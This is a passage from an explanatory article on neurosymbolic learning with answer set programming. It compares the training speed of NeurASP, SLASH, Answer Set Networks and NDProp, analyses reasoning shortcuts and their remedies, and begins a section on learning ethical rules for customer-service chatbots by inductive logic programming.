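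The probability that five images contain no 3 can be computed without listing answer sets. It is the product of five numbers, each one minus the network's probability of a 3 for that image. Listing all 59,049 answer sets and adding their probabilities gives the same result. Circuits like those in DeepProbLog can use shortcuts of this kind. *Scalable Neural-Probabilistic Answer Set Programming* reports the time per epoch for both systems. On sums of two digits, NeurASP took 3 minutes 13 seconds and DeepProbLog 8 minutes 3 seconds. On sums of four digits, NeurASP took 15 and a half hours and DeepProbLog 35 minutes.

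### One solver call per label

The list for an example depends on the program and the observation, but not on the images, so all pairs of images with a sum of 7 have the same list. The original code still called the solver for every example in the first epoch, 30,000 times for digit addition, and stored a separate list for each one. Rader and Russo store one list per label, so digit addition needs only 19 calls. They also save the lists to a file for later experiments on the same data.

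Their other main change speeds up the arithmetic that follows. The original code computed the gradient with four nested loops. For every probability in the network's output, it searched every answer set for the relevant atom. Three cards have 3 × 52 = 156 probabilities, so with 950 answer sets the code made about 150,000 searches for a single example.

The new code stores each list as a table of numbers, with one row per answer set and one column per image. For the earlier pair of images with a known sum of 1, the rows are (0, 1) and (1, 0). The code looks up the probabilities for all rows at once, which are 0.2 and 0.3 for the first row and 0.7 and 0.6 for the second. It then multiplies the probabilities in each row to get 0.06 and 0.42. PyTorch can run such operations in parallel on a graphics processor. In a test on random data with 10,000 answer sets, computing the probabilities took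 0.004 seconds instead of 0.4, and computing the gradient took 0.03 seconds instead of 24.

The table gives the training times. The solver and gradient columns show how much of the original time each of these steps took.

| Task | Original, total | Solver | Gradient | New version, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit addition | 10 min 6 s | 55 s | 4 s | 27 s |
| Member, five images | 4 h 13 min | 2 h 23 min | 1 h 38 min | 12 min 12 s |
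| Two cards | 46 min | 4 min | 17 min | 5 min 45 s |
| Three cards | 93 h (estimate) | 42 min | 89 h | 2 h 6 min |
| Four cards | over 100 days (rough estimate) | – | – | 17 h 52 min |

The original code's time for three cards is extrapolated from three epochs. The figure for four cards is much less certain, because the code took several hours to process a few hundred examples, too slow for a proper extrapolation.

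Rader and Russo attribute the largest time saving to storing the answer sets. Their breakdown supports this for Member but not for the cards. With three cards, the solver took less than 1% of the original time, while the gradient loops that processed the long lists of answer sets took 95%. On digit addition, the solver and the gradient together took only about one minute of the ten, so most of the saving there must have come from something else, probably from running images through the network in batches instead of one example at a time.

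### Accuracy on the cards

The new version made it possible to test whether a network can learn from such long lists at all. These are averages over five runs:

| Cards per example | Answer sets per label | Cards read correctly | Totals correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 98% | 97% |
| 3 | 950 | 94% | 83% |
| 4 | 40,130 | 86% | 60% |

The values in the last column fall mostly because the network must read every card correctly. If a network reads 94% of cards correctly and its errors are independent, it reads three in a row correctly 83% of the time. At 86% per card, it would read four in a row correctly 55% of the time, a little below the measured 60%.

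Card-reading accuracy fell from 98% with two-card totals to 86% with four-card totals because a four-card example contains twice as many cards, but its label gives far less information about each one. The results also varied more between runs, with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points for four cards against 2 for two. Faster code wouldn't help, because the label would be just as ambiguous.

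Rader and Russo say they timed each task for the number of epochs needed to reach 90% accuracy. On four cards, however, the average network in their accuracy test fell short of 90% on both measures, so 18 hours may not be enough to train a network that does the task well. In a variant where several cards share a value, the network also learned to give correct totals from wrongly identified cards.

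### When each example brings its own facts

Storing one list per label works only if every example with that label uses the same program. In Member, the given digit varies between examples, but Rader and Russo count it as part of the label, which makes 20 labels.

In the shortest-path task of Yang and colleagues, however, the end nodes and removed edges differ between examples and change the answer sets. Without the rule about removed edges, the list depends only on the end nodes, so 120 lists would cover the dataset. With that rule, there are about 88 million combinations of end nodes and removed edges, so hardly any two of the 960 training examples would share a list. The new cache would therefore avoid almost no solver calls in the first epoch. Stored lists would still help in the other 499 epochs, but the original code already reused them there. The 63,000 Sudoku puzzles in text form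 have the same problem, because each has its own given digits.

A programmer can sometimes avoid this. Removing an edge can eliminate a path but never create one, so the solver could list all simple paths between two nodes of the complete grid once (there are 184 between opposite corners). For each example, ordinary code could then discard the paths that use a removed edge and keep the shortest of those that remain. The selection of the shortest paths must come last because some examples need detours that are not among the shortest paths on the complete grid.

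Crossing answer sets off the old list doesn't work when a new fact can create an answer set. For example, adding `married(dilbert)` to the program about Dilbert produces an answer set that wasn't in the list. Programs with defaults and exceptions are therefore the hardest to speed up this way. Rader and Russo tested only sums and membership, which use neither.

### SLASH and pruning

SLASH, the extension of NeurASP from the Technical University of Darmstadt, also accepts probabilistic circuits, which can estimate how probable an image is as well as which digit it shows.

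SLASH can shorten the lists with SAME, a method that removes improbable values before the solver runs. For each output, SAME keeps the fewest values whose probabilities add up to at least 99% and deletes the rest from the choice rule. If three values remain for each of four images, the solver considers 81 combinations instead of 10,000.

An untrained network gives all digits similar probabilities, so little can be pruned at first. On sums of four digits with pruning, the first epoch took 13 minutes 37 seconds, and the next nine averaged 14 seconds each. Without pruning, an epoch took nearly 52 minutes. Final accuracy was 98.71% with pruning and 98.75% without.

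SLASH's developers also tried keeping only the ten most probable answer sets. This discards answer sets from the start of training, when their ranking is close to random. An ordinary neural network still learned the digits, but with a probabilistic circuit, accuracy on sums of four digits fell from 95% to 33%.

Pruning can prevent training from correcting a network's confident mistake. If SLASH drops the true digit from the choice rule, any answer sets that remain contain a wrong digit, and there may be none left. Pruning also makes the lists of answer sets depend on the images, so SLASH can't store them by label. It calls the solver for every example in every epoch, or 90,000 times over three epochs of digit addition. Rader and Russo found that SLASH took 6 hours 22 minutes on Member with five images, longer than the original NeurASP.

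*Scalable Neural-Probabilistic Answer Set Programming* also tests SLASH on questions about photographs. The networks choose among 500 object names, 609 attributes and 229 relations, and the program adds 3,387 entries of general knowledge. After training on 10,000 questions with two conditions each, SLASH put 77.8% of the correct objects among its top five answers on two-condition questions and 64.9% on six-condition questions. Scallop, a system based on the simpler logic language Datalog, keeps only the ten most probable derivations and scored 76.5% and 77.0% on the same two question lengths. SLASH could not answer some questions because they had exponentially many answer sets.

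In another test, the developers moved part of the search out of the solver. The network described up to ten objects in a picture without a fixed order, and there are 10!, or about 3.6 million, ways to match ten descriptions to ten objects. They matched them with the Hungarian algorithm, a standard fast method for such problems, and gave the result to the program. Training with pruning still took over five days, compared with 26 hours for a network without rules, and raised average precision from 90.2% to 92.5%. Part of the extra time came from running the probabilistic circuits.

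### Answer Set Networks

In *Thinking, Fast and Not So Slowly*, Skryagin, Ochs and colleagues (2024) moved the solving itself to a graphics processor. Their Answer Set Networks turn a grounded program into a graph with nodes for its atoms and rule bodies. For each combination of choices, the software copies the graph and removes the connections to values not chosen. It then passes truth values along the remaining connections, starting from a node that is always true. If "true" reaches a node for contradictions, the software discards that combination. The graphics processor works on many copies at once, and SLASH uses the surviving combinations in place of the solver's list.

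The average times per epoch for sums of two, three and four digits were:

| System | Two digits | Three digits | Four digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurASP, original | 3 min 13 s | 32 min 26 s | 15 h 29 min |
| DeepProbLog | 8 min 3 s | 15 min 36 s | 34 min 54 s |
| SLASH | 24 s | 1 min 42 s | 51 min 49 s |
| SLASH with pruning | 17 s | 17 s | 1 min 35 s |
| SLASH with Answer Set Networks | 5 s | 9 s | 35 s |

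Skryagin and colleagues report times for DeepProbLog and the two older versions of SLASH that match those in the 2023 paper to the second. They probably reused the earlier measurements. If so, newer hardware could explain some of the lead in the last row.

Answer Set Networks can't handle programs in which an atom depends on itself through other rules. This excludes the recursive definition of reachability in NeurASP's path program. The number of graph copies still grows exponentially with the number of digits, reaching a million for six digits. Skryagin and colleagues acknowledge this growth and suggest discarding unpromising combinations early, as ordinary solvers do.

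The approach works best when someone needs to solve a small program many times. To map where drones may fly over Paris, Skryagin and colleagues solved one program for each of 42 million points in under 57 minutes. They estimated that SLASH with its usual solver would need more than five days.

They also used rules to fine-tune Llama 2, a language model with seven billion parameters, on the relations between celebrities and their parents. Each training example gave the relation in one direction, and the rules derived the other. An epoch took 189 seconds with rules and 50 without, and they attribute the whole difference to extra passes through the language model. With a network that large, the time spent solving such a small program hardly matters. Accuracy rose from 72.8% to 82.2% in the harder direction and fell from 95.1% to 90.9% in the easier one.

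### Embed2Sym and dPASP

Embed2Sym doesn't need to list the answer sets for each label. *A-NeSI* (2022) describes its three steps. Embed2Sym first trains a network to predict the sum from the images, without any rules. It then clusters the network's internal representations of the digits. Finally, it uses symbolic reasoning to work out which digit each cluster represents.

The number of possible assignments in Embed2Sym's last step depends on the number of concepts, not the number of images. Ten clusters can be assigned to ten digits in about 3.6 million ways. Embed2Sym could therefore solve Member with 20 images, where a NeurASP list can have $9^{20}$ entries, or about $10^{19}$. But 52 clusters can be assigned in 52! ways, roughly $8 \times 10^{67}$, and Embed2Sym hit the 24-hour limit on every card task that Rader and Russo gave it.

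The clustering can fail too. *The Role of Foundation Models in Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* (2024) describes a card-game task in which the standard version of Embed2Sym did not separate the cards into 52 clusters. The experimenters also had to stop the search for labels after 60 seconds and accept the best assignment so far. The network also has to learn addition from examples, although the rule is available.

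dPASP, the system by Geh and colleagues that can report bounds on a probability, also trains networks through a fixed answer set program. Rader and Russo mention it but did not time it. The bounds are no obvious help with speed, because each is still a sum over total choices.

### NDProp's decisions and propagation

NDProp, the solver by Eiter and colleagues, builds on a procedure that alternates between a decision step and a propagation step. It begins with the atoms that follow from the facts without using `not`, and treats all others as undecided. The decision step declares one or more undecided atoms false, and the propagation step applies the rules to derive whatever now follows. The procedure stops when no atom is undecided, and it succeeds if no atom is both true and false.

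Take the version of the Dilbert program with two answer sets:

```
man.
husband :- man, not single.
single  :- man, not husband.
```

At the start, `man` is true and the other two atoms are undecided. Declaring `husband` false makes the last rule derive `single`, which gives one answer set. Declaring `single` false gives the other answer set. Declaring both false makes the rules derive both, so the run fails with a contradiction.

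The procedure never assumes that an atom is true, so every true atom comes from a rule, as the definition of an answer set requires. Eiter and colleagues prove that successful runs produce exactly the answer sets of a program.

NDProp makes these steps trainable by replacing true and false with degrees. Each atom has a degree of truth $\tau$ and a degree of falsity $\phi$, both between 0 and 1. A small neural network decides how far to raise each $\phi$, and the rules then update each $\tau$. In the version for digit tasks, a rule's body has the product of its parts as its degree, with $\phi$ standing in for a negated atom. The final score of an atom is

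$$p = \frac{\tau + 1 - \phi}{2}$$

Suppose the network raises the falsity of `husband` to 0.9 and that of `single` to 0.1. The rules then give `single` a truth of 0.9 and `husband` a truth of 0.1, so `single` scores 0.9 and `husband` scores 0.1. An atom scores 0.5 if it is undecided, with both degrees at 0, or contradictory, with both at 1. If propagation has run to its end and all scores are exactly 0 or 1, the result is an answer set. Training therefore pushes the scores towards 0 and 1.

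These degrees only approximate probabilities. For the two images whose digits are known to sum to 1, the two ways of reaching that sum have degrees of 0.06 and 0.42. NDProp combines them as 0.06 + 0.42 − 0.06 × 0.42 = 0.455, as if both could happen at once, whereas NeurASP computes the exact probability, 0.48.

NDProp can also fail to find an answer set when one exists, whereas an ordinary ASP solver will find one given enough time. After training on random programs with 11 to 50 atoms, NDProp found an answer set for 96% of new programs of that size in one family and 86% in another. For programs with 51 to 100 atoms, it found one for 42% and 37%, respectively.

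Eiter and colleagues leave constraints, choice rules and aggregates for future work. Programmers can imitate some of these with ordinary rules. For their 4 by 4 Sudoku boards, they replaced the choice of a digit with rules that derive each digit when the other three are absent. They wrote the bans on repeats in this form:

```
bad :- digit(1,1,1), digit(1,2,1), not bad.
```

This is the contradiction trick that gives constraints their meaning in ordinary ASP. It works, but it makes programs longer, and NDProp has to process every ground rule for every example. In a task with handwritten digits and arithmetic operators, the program had so many ground atoms that NDProp took 346 seconds to train, while SLASH took 166.

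On the other five tasks in that comparison, NDProp trained faster than both NeurASP and SLASH. On test examples, it was on average 41.8 times faster than NeurASP and 6.8 times faster than SLASH. The speedup over NeurASP ranged from 3.5 times on the operator task to 113 times on Member with five images. On Member, NDProp was only about 1.5 times faster than SLASH.

### Two results for Member

Eiter and colleagues gave each system up to 3,000 seconds to train on 10,000 Member examples with five images each. NDProp finished ten epochs in 969 seconds and answered 97.5% of the test questions correctly. The original NeurASP did not finish one epoch and scored 59.67%. Rader and Russo report 98% for their faster NeurASP on the same kind of task.

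A system that always answers "no" would score about the same as NeurASP's 59.67%, because five random digits fail to include a given digit 59% of the time. NeurASP also recognised only 11.56% of the digits, close to the 10% expected from guessing, so its score doesn't mean that it had learned part of the task. The low score reflects the time limit, and the same training method reached 98% when it had time to finish.

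The faster NeurASP probably still takes longer than NDProp on this task. It took 12 minutes on 1,000 examples, including about five minutes of solver calls that wouldn't increase with a larger dataset. If the run had three epochs, as the paper's count of solver calls suggests, an epoch with 10,000 examples would take about 23 minutes, not counting the solver calls. The faster NeurASP would then complete one epoch and almost all of a second within 3,000 seconds.

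On digit addition the order is reversed. The faster NeurASP took about 9 seconds per epoch and NDProp took 16, both with 30,000 examples and on similar hardware. This fits how the two systems work, since a list of five or so answer sets takes much less time to process than a list of 50,000. The comparison is rough, because neither paper tests the other's system, and Eiter and colleagues did not try the playing cards.

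## Right answers from wrong concepts

Faster training is of little use if the network learns the wrong concepts. When only the task answers have labels, the rules restrict how the concepts relate to one another, and a network can satisfy them with concepts that don't match the images. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut, which *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) defines as a set of concept probabilities that fits the training data as well as possible but differs from the true concepts.

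Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview of the problem, give the example of a car that must stop for pedestrians and for red lights. In ASP the rules would be:

```
stop :- pedestrian.
stop :- red_light.
```

Suppose the training data contain only dashcam images and the correct action. A network that reports a red light whenever there is either a red light or a pedestrian gets every action right, because both rules lead to `stop`. Neither the training loss nor a test of the car's decisions reveals the mistake. It comes out when someone changes the rules, for instance to let the car proceed in an emergency if no pedestrian is on the road:

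```
go :- emergency, not pedestrian.
```

When a pedestrian is in front of the car, the network detects the person but labels them as a red light. It outputs no pedestrian, so `not pedestrian` holds and the program lets the car drive on.

### Four outputs and eight mappings

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, work through a case small enough to count by hand. Let $n_0$, $n_1$, $n_2$ and $n_3$ be the digits that a network reports for images of a 0, a 1, a 2 and a 3. The training data pair a 0 with a 3 and a 1 with a 2, so the network has to satisfy two sums:

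$$n_0 + n_3 = 3, \qquad n_1 + n_2 = 3$$

If the network reports a different digit for each kind of image, eight mappings satisfy both:

| Image of 0 | Image of 1 | Image of 2 | Image of 3 | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | intended |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | shortcut |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | shortcut |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | shortcut |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | shortcut |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | shortcut |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | shortcut |
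| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | shortcut |

Now suppose someone fixes $n_1$ at 1. Then $n_2$ must be 2, and $n_0$ and $n_3$ must be 0 and 3 in either order, which leaves two mappings. The paper's appendix works through the same step and also gets two, but the introduction gives four. Four would be right if two kinds of image could share a digit, because $n_0$ and $n_3$ could then also be 1 and 2 in either order. But then there would have been 16 mappings at the start, not eight.

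More varied training pairs would also remove the shortcuts, without anyone having to label a digit. If the data included pairs of a 0 and a 1, with a sum of 1, and pairs of a 1 and a 3, with a sum of 4, only the intended mapping would fit, even with sharing allowed. NeurASP could learn digits from sums because its training data contained all kinds of pairs. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, show that if the data contain only 0 with 6 and 2 with 8, a network can read the first pair as 3 and 3 and the second as 5 and 5 and still get every sum right.

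### Cards that share a value

More training data cannot remove some shortcuts, because the rule itself does not distinguish between two concepts. Rader and Russo created this situation in a second version of their card task. In the version described earlier, every card has a different value, but in the second, a card's value is its rank, from 2 to 14, multiplied by 1, 2, 3 or 4 depending on the suit. The 3 of Clubs (3 × 2) and the 2 of Spades (2 × 3) are therefore both worth 6. The label is again the total for all the cards shown.

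| Cards per example | Own values: cards correct | Shared values: totals correct | Shared values: cards correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 98% | 67% |
| 3 | 94% | 90% | 66% |
| 4 | 86% | 74% | 58% |

With two cards and shared values, the network got 98% of the totals right but misidentified a third of the cards. It could not have identified many more, because the total depends only on the cards' values, and the 52 cards have only 34 different values. A network that recognised every value perfectly and then guessed among the cards with that value would identify 34 / 52, or about 65%, of the cards on average, which is close to the measured 67%. The average would be the same if the network gave all cards of one value the same name.

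Rader and Russo found both patterns, with some cards merged under one name and others swapped. The five runs reached the same accuracy for totals but quite different accuracies for cards, because each run learned a different wrong assignment. Twenty-one cards each have a unique value, but the other 31 can exchange names in about 2.65 million ways without changing any total.

### When the rules determine the concepts

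Takemura and colleagues ask when a set of rules leaves only the intended mapping. They start with a condition called discrimination, which requires that swapping two values in a valid mapping never produces another valid mapping. The four-output example fails this condition because swapping 1 and 2 turns (0, 1, 2, 3) into (0, 2, 1, 3), which also satisfies both sums. Rules without shortcuts always meet it, because if only the intended mapping is valid, any swap produces an invalid one.

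But rules can meet the condition and still have shortcuts. Take three outputs with the values 0, 1 and 2, where each output must be one more than the output before it and 0 follows 2. The intended mapping is (0, 1, 2), but (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) also satisfy the rules. Swapping two values never turns one of these mappings into another, because they differ by a rotation, which moves all three values at once. For example, swapping 0 and 1 in the intended mapping gives (1, 0, 2), where 0 wrongly follows 1.

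Discrimination is still useful as a quick first test. With ten digits, a computer can try all 45 possible swaps on the intended mapping almost instantly. If any swap satisfies the rules, there is a shortcut, but a shortcut may still exist if no swap satisfies them.

Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether rules are free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so a fast test that always gives the right answer probably doesn't exist. Checking a given shortcut is quick, but proving that there is none is as hard, in the worst case, as proving that a logical formula has no solution. Their proof translates a formula into a set of rules. Each variable gets two outputs and two values, so every permitted mapping represents one way of making the variables true or false. An extra variable ensures that the intended mapping is not a solution, but the rules always accept it. They accept any other mapping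 only if it satisfies the formula, so the shortcuts match the formula's solutions one for one.

The same translation shows that counting shortcuts is #P-complete, as hard as counting the solutions of a formula. Takemura and colleagues prove that finding the smallest set of extra constraints that removes every shortcut is NP-hard. Their proof covers the case where outputs may share values and the constraints come from a fixed list, in which a single constraint may fix several outputs.

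### Searching for shortcuts with a solver

Worst-case results don't prevent a solver from handling many practical cases, and ASP suits this search well because its solvers can list every solution. For the four outputs, the program is short:

```
output(n0). output(n1). output(n2). output(n3).
val(0..3).
{maps(N,V) : val(V)} = 1 :- output(N).
{maps(N,V) : output(N)} = 1 :- val(V).
:- maps(n0,A), maps(n3,B), A+B != 3.
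:- maps(n1,A), maps(n2,B), A+B != 3.
:- maps(n0,0), maps(n1,1), maps(n2,2), maps(n3,3).
```

The first choice rule gives every output one value, and the second prevents two outputs from sharing a value. Two constraints encode the sums, and the last line excludes the intended mapping. Every answer set is therefore a shortcut, and the solver finds seven. If the program had no answer set, the rules would determine the concepts. Deleting the second choice rule allows shared values and raises the number of shortcuts to 15.

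Takemura and colleagues repair the rules in a loop. They take any shortcut the solver finds, pick an output on which it differs from the intended mapping, fix that output to its intended value, and search again. For the shortcut (0, 2, 1, 3), the loop might add `:- not maps(n1,1).` This leaves one shortcut, (3, 1, 2, 0), and fixing $n_0$ at 0 removes it.

Fixing an output in this program takes one added line, but fixing it through training requires data. The added constraint means that the network must read images of a 1 as a 1, and enforcing that during training requires images known to show a 1. A repair of this kind therefore identifies the concepts that need labelled examples.

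The list can be short. If there are $r$ values and $k$ shortcuts, identifying the intended mapping takes at least

$$\lceil \log_r (k+1) \rceil$$

labels, because each label can have only $r$ different answers. For the four outputs this gives $\log_4 8 = 1.5$, rounded up to 2. Two labels are enough if they are for $n_0$ and $n_1$, but a label for $n_3$ after $n_0$ would be wasted, since the sum already determines it. Takemura and colleagues recommend asking each time about the output for which the remaining mappings have the most different values. By the same reasoning, 18 labels would settle the card task if no two cards may share a name. Within each group of cards that have the same value, every card but one needs a label.

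The search and the repair were tested on eight tasks from RSBench, a collection built for studying reasoning shortcuts. The MNIST tasks use handwritten digits, Kandinsky and CLE4EVR use objects of various shapes and colours, and the two OIA tasks use driving scenes. The search stopped at 10,000 shortcuts and never took much more than half a second.

| Task | Outputs | Shortcuts, shared values allowed | Shortcuts, no shared values | Outputs fixed in repair |
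|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Kandinsky (reduced) | 8 | 10,000 or more | 3,455 | 8 |
| CLE4EVR | 8 | 10,000 or more | 5,759 | failed |
| BDD-OIA | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more | 21 |
| SDD-OIA | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more | failed |

The last column shows repairs when shared values are allowed. On the digit tasks, fixing one or two outputs was enough. On Kandinsky and BDD-OIA, the loop fixed every output, so the rules saved no labels. The counts for the driving tasks may be too high, because Takemura and colleagues represented each dataset by eight hand-made examples, and the full data could exclude more mappings.

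The two failures are puzzling because every round of the loop fixes a previously free output, so a task with 21 outputs should finish within 21 rounds, and the limit was 100. Takemura and colleagues link the failure on SDD-OIA to how hard it is to find the smallest repair, but the loop doesn't look for the smallest one. Presumably the code or the encoding of these tasks differs from the published description.

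The zero for MNIST-Half also depends on the ban on shared values. The task trains on four sums of the digits 0 to 4, namely 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. A network that reads 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3 gets all four right, but it breaks the ban by reading both 2 and 4 as 3. Ordinary training has no such ban. NeurASP gives the solver one example at a time, and a rule about a single pair of images can't require the network to use every digit somewhere in the dataset. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, trained DeepProbLog and two other systems on MNIST-Half. All three got at least 90% of the sums right but only about 43% of the digits. On sums not in the training data, they got almost none right.

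### Why independent outputs can't express doubt

If the rules and the data allow two mappings, a network could at least divide its probability between them, so that a user could see which concepts are unreliable. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) shows that most current systems can't do this. It lists NeurASP, DeepProbLog and Scallop among the systems that treat the outputs as independent.

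In MNIST-XOR, for example, each input is a pair of images, each showing a 0 or a 1, and the label is whether the two digits differ. Swapping all 0s and 1s leaves every label correct. In 20 training runs, the network always learned to predict the label, but in 11 of them it classified every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0. Nothing in the data favours either mapping, so a roughly even split is expected.

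For two images with different digits, a network in doubt should give the pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0) a probability of 0.5 each. Independent outputs can't do this. As with the lookalike 1s and 7s, multiplying two 50% chances gives each of the four pairs 0.25, so the correct label gets only 0.5. With $p$ and $q$ for the probabilities that the first and the second image show a 1, the probability that the digits differ is

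$$p(1-q) + (1-p)q$$

This reaches 1 only when one of the two probabilities is 1 and the other is 0. Training on the label therefore pushes the network's probabilities toward a single mapping, and small differences in its random starting weights can determine which one.

Van Krieken and colleagues prove that independent outputs can rarely represent doubt. They can do so only if the concepts the network is sure of already determine the task answer, whatever values the uncertain concepts take. This can't happen with a rule that needs the values of all its concepts to give an answer.

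A programmer who knows about the swap can add the doubt to the program. Van Krieken and colleagues point out that extra probabilistic facts can express such dependence, though the programs in shared benchmarks don't include them. With the probabilistic rules in NeurASP's 2023 appendix, it might look like this, where `read` comes from the network:

```
0.5: swapped.
digit(X,V)   :- read(X,V), not swapped.
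digit(X,1-V) :- read(X,V), swapped.
```

If the network classifies the images as 0 and 1, the program gives (0, 1) and (1, 0) a probability of 0.5 each, and the digits differ in both cases. The solver search by Takemura and colleagues could supply the mappings to include, at least when there are few of them.

Another option is to change the network so that its outputs are no longer independent. Van Krieken and colleagues tried a joint network, with one output for each of the four pairs, and a sequential network, which predicts the second digit given the first. They trained these networks with either semantic loss or a loss that favours equal probabilities for all permitted pairs. They also used a second task without shortcuts, in which the label is "no" only when both digits are 1. Calibration error is the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy.

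| Network | Loss | Task without shortcuts: digits correct | MNIST-XOR: calibration error for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | semantic | 99.9% | 55.0% |
| Sequential | semantic | 99.9% | 55.0% |
| Sequential | equal probabilities | 88.8% | 10.2% |
| Joint | equal probabilities | 75.7% | 6.6% |

The networks that gave uncertain predictions for the swapped digits were also worse at learning digits that the labels did determine. The joint network did worst because it treats the four pairs as unrelated, so what it learns about a 1 in one pair doesn't carry over to another. None of these combinations did best on both tasks, and a programmer who doesn't know whether a task has shortcuts would not know which to choose.

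### Training several networks to disagree

BEARS, a method by Marconato and colleagues, estimates uncertainty by averaging the outputs of several networks. It trains the networks in turn, requiring each to give the right task answers and rewarding it for assigning different concepts from the earlier networks. If one network labels both pedestrians and red lights "red light", and another labels both "pedestrian", the average is 50% for each label. Both networks label green lights the same way, so the average stays confident there.

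On MNIST-Half, BEARS reduced DeepProbLog's calibration error for digits from 69% to 37%. On BDD-OIA, which uses real dashcam images, it reduced the calibration error for concepts from 84% to 58%. Both errors are still large, and BEARS doesn't correct the concepts. When its networks give a concept different wrong names, averaging them only warns the user that the concept may be wrong, and the user still has to act on the warning. Training time also grows with the number of networks, and Marconato and colleagues used between five and ten.

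The same experiments show that confidence in the task answer is not a reliable guide to whether the concepts are right. Before BEARS, DeepProbLog's calibration error for the sums in MNIST-Half was only 2%, but the model was far too confident in the digits.

A model's uncertainty about concepts can also help decide which examples to label. On a Kandinsky task, Marconato and colleagues first trained DeepProbLog with ten labelled red squares, then requested labels for the objects on which its predictions were least confident. With BEARS, 50 requests raised concept accuracy above 90%. Without BEARS, accuracy levelled off at around 75%, no better than with randomly chosen objects, because a network that is confident about every object gives no basis for choosing which ones to label.

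### Prototypes from a few labelled images

Labelling the concepts is the most reliable remedy, and the main objection to it is cost. Andolfi and Giunchiglia try to get more out of each label. Their network turns an image into a point in a space with many dimensions. The average point of the labelled images for a concept is its prototype, and a new image gets a high probability for a concept if its point lies near that prototype:

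$$P(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{-\lVert z - m_c \rVert^2}}{\sum_{c'} e^{-\lVert z - m_{c'} \rVert^2}}$$

Here $z$ is the point for image $x$ and $m_c$ is the prototype of concept $c$. The probabilities then go into the rules as usual.

In an ordinary network, the update for an unlabelled image depends only on how well the outputs satisfy the rules, so the network can drift towards any mapping the rules permit. With prototypes, the update also depends on which labelled images the new one resembles. Andolfi and Giunchiglia illustrate this with a photograph of a dog and the rules that dogs and cats are mammals, ducks are birds and sharks are fish. In an ordinary network, the training signal is about 1 for each of the four animals. With prototypes, it is about 2 for the dog, 0.3 for the cat, 0.25 for the duck and 0.0005 for the shark. Training on the rules therefore mostly adjusts the concept that the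 picture already resembles.

With one labelled image per concept, DeepProbLog's average F1 score across concepts rose from 4% to 96% on MNIST-EvenOdd and from 25% to 94% on a Kandinsky task. F1 combines missed and false detections. These are by far the largest gains among the remedies here, and for digits the method requires ten labelled images.

The method assumes that images of the same concept lie close together. This is reasonable for digits and coloured shapes, but less obviously so for a concept such as a clear lane, which can look very different from one street to the next. If there is only one example, it becomes the prototype even if it is untypical. Andolfi and Giunchiglia nevertheless report better concepts on BDD-OIA as well. However, Marconato and colleagues, whose overview covers prototypes, describe finding effective remedies that don't require much labelling as an open problem.

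### What a log of satisfied rules can get wrong

A system that combines a network with rules can log the facts it used, the rules that applied and the constraints it checked for every decision. This readable record is a large part of the case for such systems. With a reasoning shortcut, every logical step in the log can be valid even though the log is wrong about what was in the camera image. In the overview's example, the car stops for a pedestrian, but the log lists a red light as the reason.

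Formal verification has the same weakness. A tool may prove that the car stops whenever the symbol `pedestrian` is true. If the network reports pedestrians as red lights, the proof is still correct, but it doesn't guarantee that the car will stop for people on the road. According to *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023), such shortcuts can occur in any system if wrong concepts can lead to the right answer and training doesn't measure concept quality.

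An auditor therefore has to compare some of the logged concepts with the images. In Rader and Russo's two-card task with shared values, an auditor who checked 100 totals would find about two errors and might well approve the system, while one who checked 100 card names would find about 33 errors.

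## Ethical rules for chatbots, written by hand and learned from cases

In perception tasks such as adding two digits, everyone agreed on the rules, and the hard part was getting a network to recognise the digits. A company that wants an honest chatbot can easily read its answers, but it has to work out which ones count as dishonest, because the instruction to be honest doesn't specify that.

Dyoub and colleagues studied this problem in customer service in 2019. They consider it normal to play up a product's best features, but misleading to sell a product as a healthy way to lose weight without significant evidence. A typical code of ethics has no rule for telling these apart. A few months earlier, Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi had written about human employees in *Learning Answer Set Programming Rules For Ethical Machines*. They quote one company's promise there and ask how anyone could define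 it precisely: "We shall ensure all correspondence is easy to understand, professional and accurate."

Experts can't write a rule for every situation in advance, so the chatbot system starts with a few handwritten rules and learns the missing ones from cases that a trainer has judged. One handwritten rule makes incorrect answers unethical:

```
unethical(V) :- not_correct(V), answer(V).
```

The underscore makes `not_correct` an ordinary atom, so someone has to supply it as a fact. With a space, `not correct(V)` would be default negation, and every answer that nobody had confirmed as correct would count as unethical.

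### Inductive logic programming and ILED

Inductive logic programming (ILP) starts from background knowledge $B$ and two sets of examples. In this application, the positive examples $E^+$ are the answers that the trainer judged unethical, and the negative examples $E^-$ are the acceptable ones. The learner looks for a set of rules $H$, the hypothesis, that together with $B$ derives every positive example and none of the negative ones:

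$$B \cup H \models E^+, \qquad B \cup H \not\models E^-$$

*Incremental Learning of Event Definitions with Inductive Logic Programming* (Katzouris, Artikis and Paliouras, 2014) describes how a learner can repair a hypothesis that misclassifies an example. If the hypothesis misses a positive example, the learner generalises it by adding a rule or dropping a condition. If it covers a negative example, the learner specialises it by adding a condition or removing a rule.

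The search needs limits, and mode declarations provide them. They are templates for what may appear in the head and the body of a rule. In the chatbot paper the only head is `unethical(V)`, and the body may use three conditions:

```
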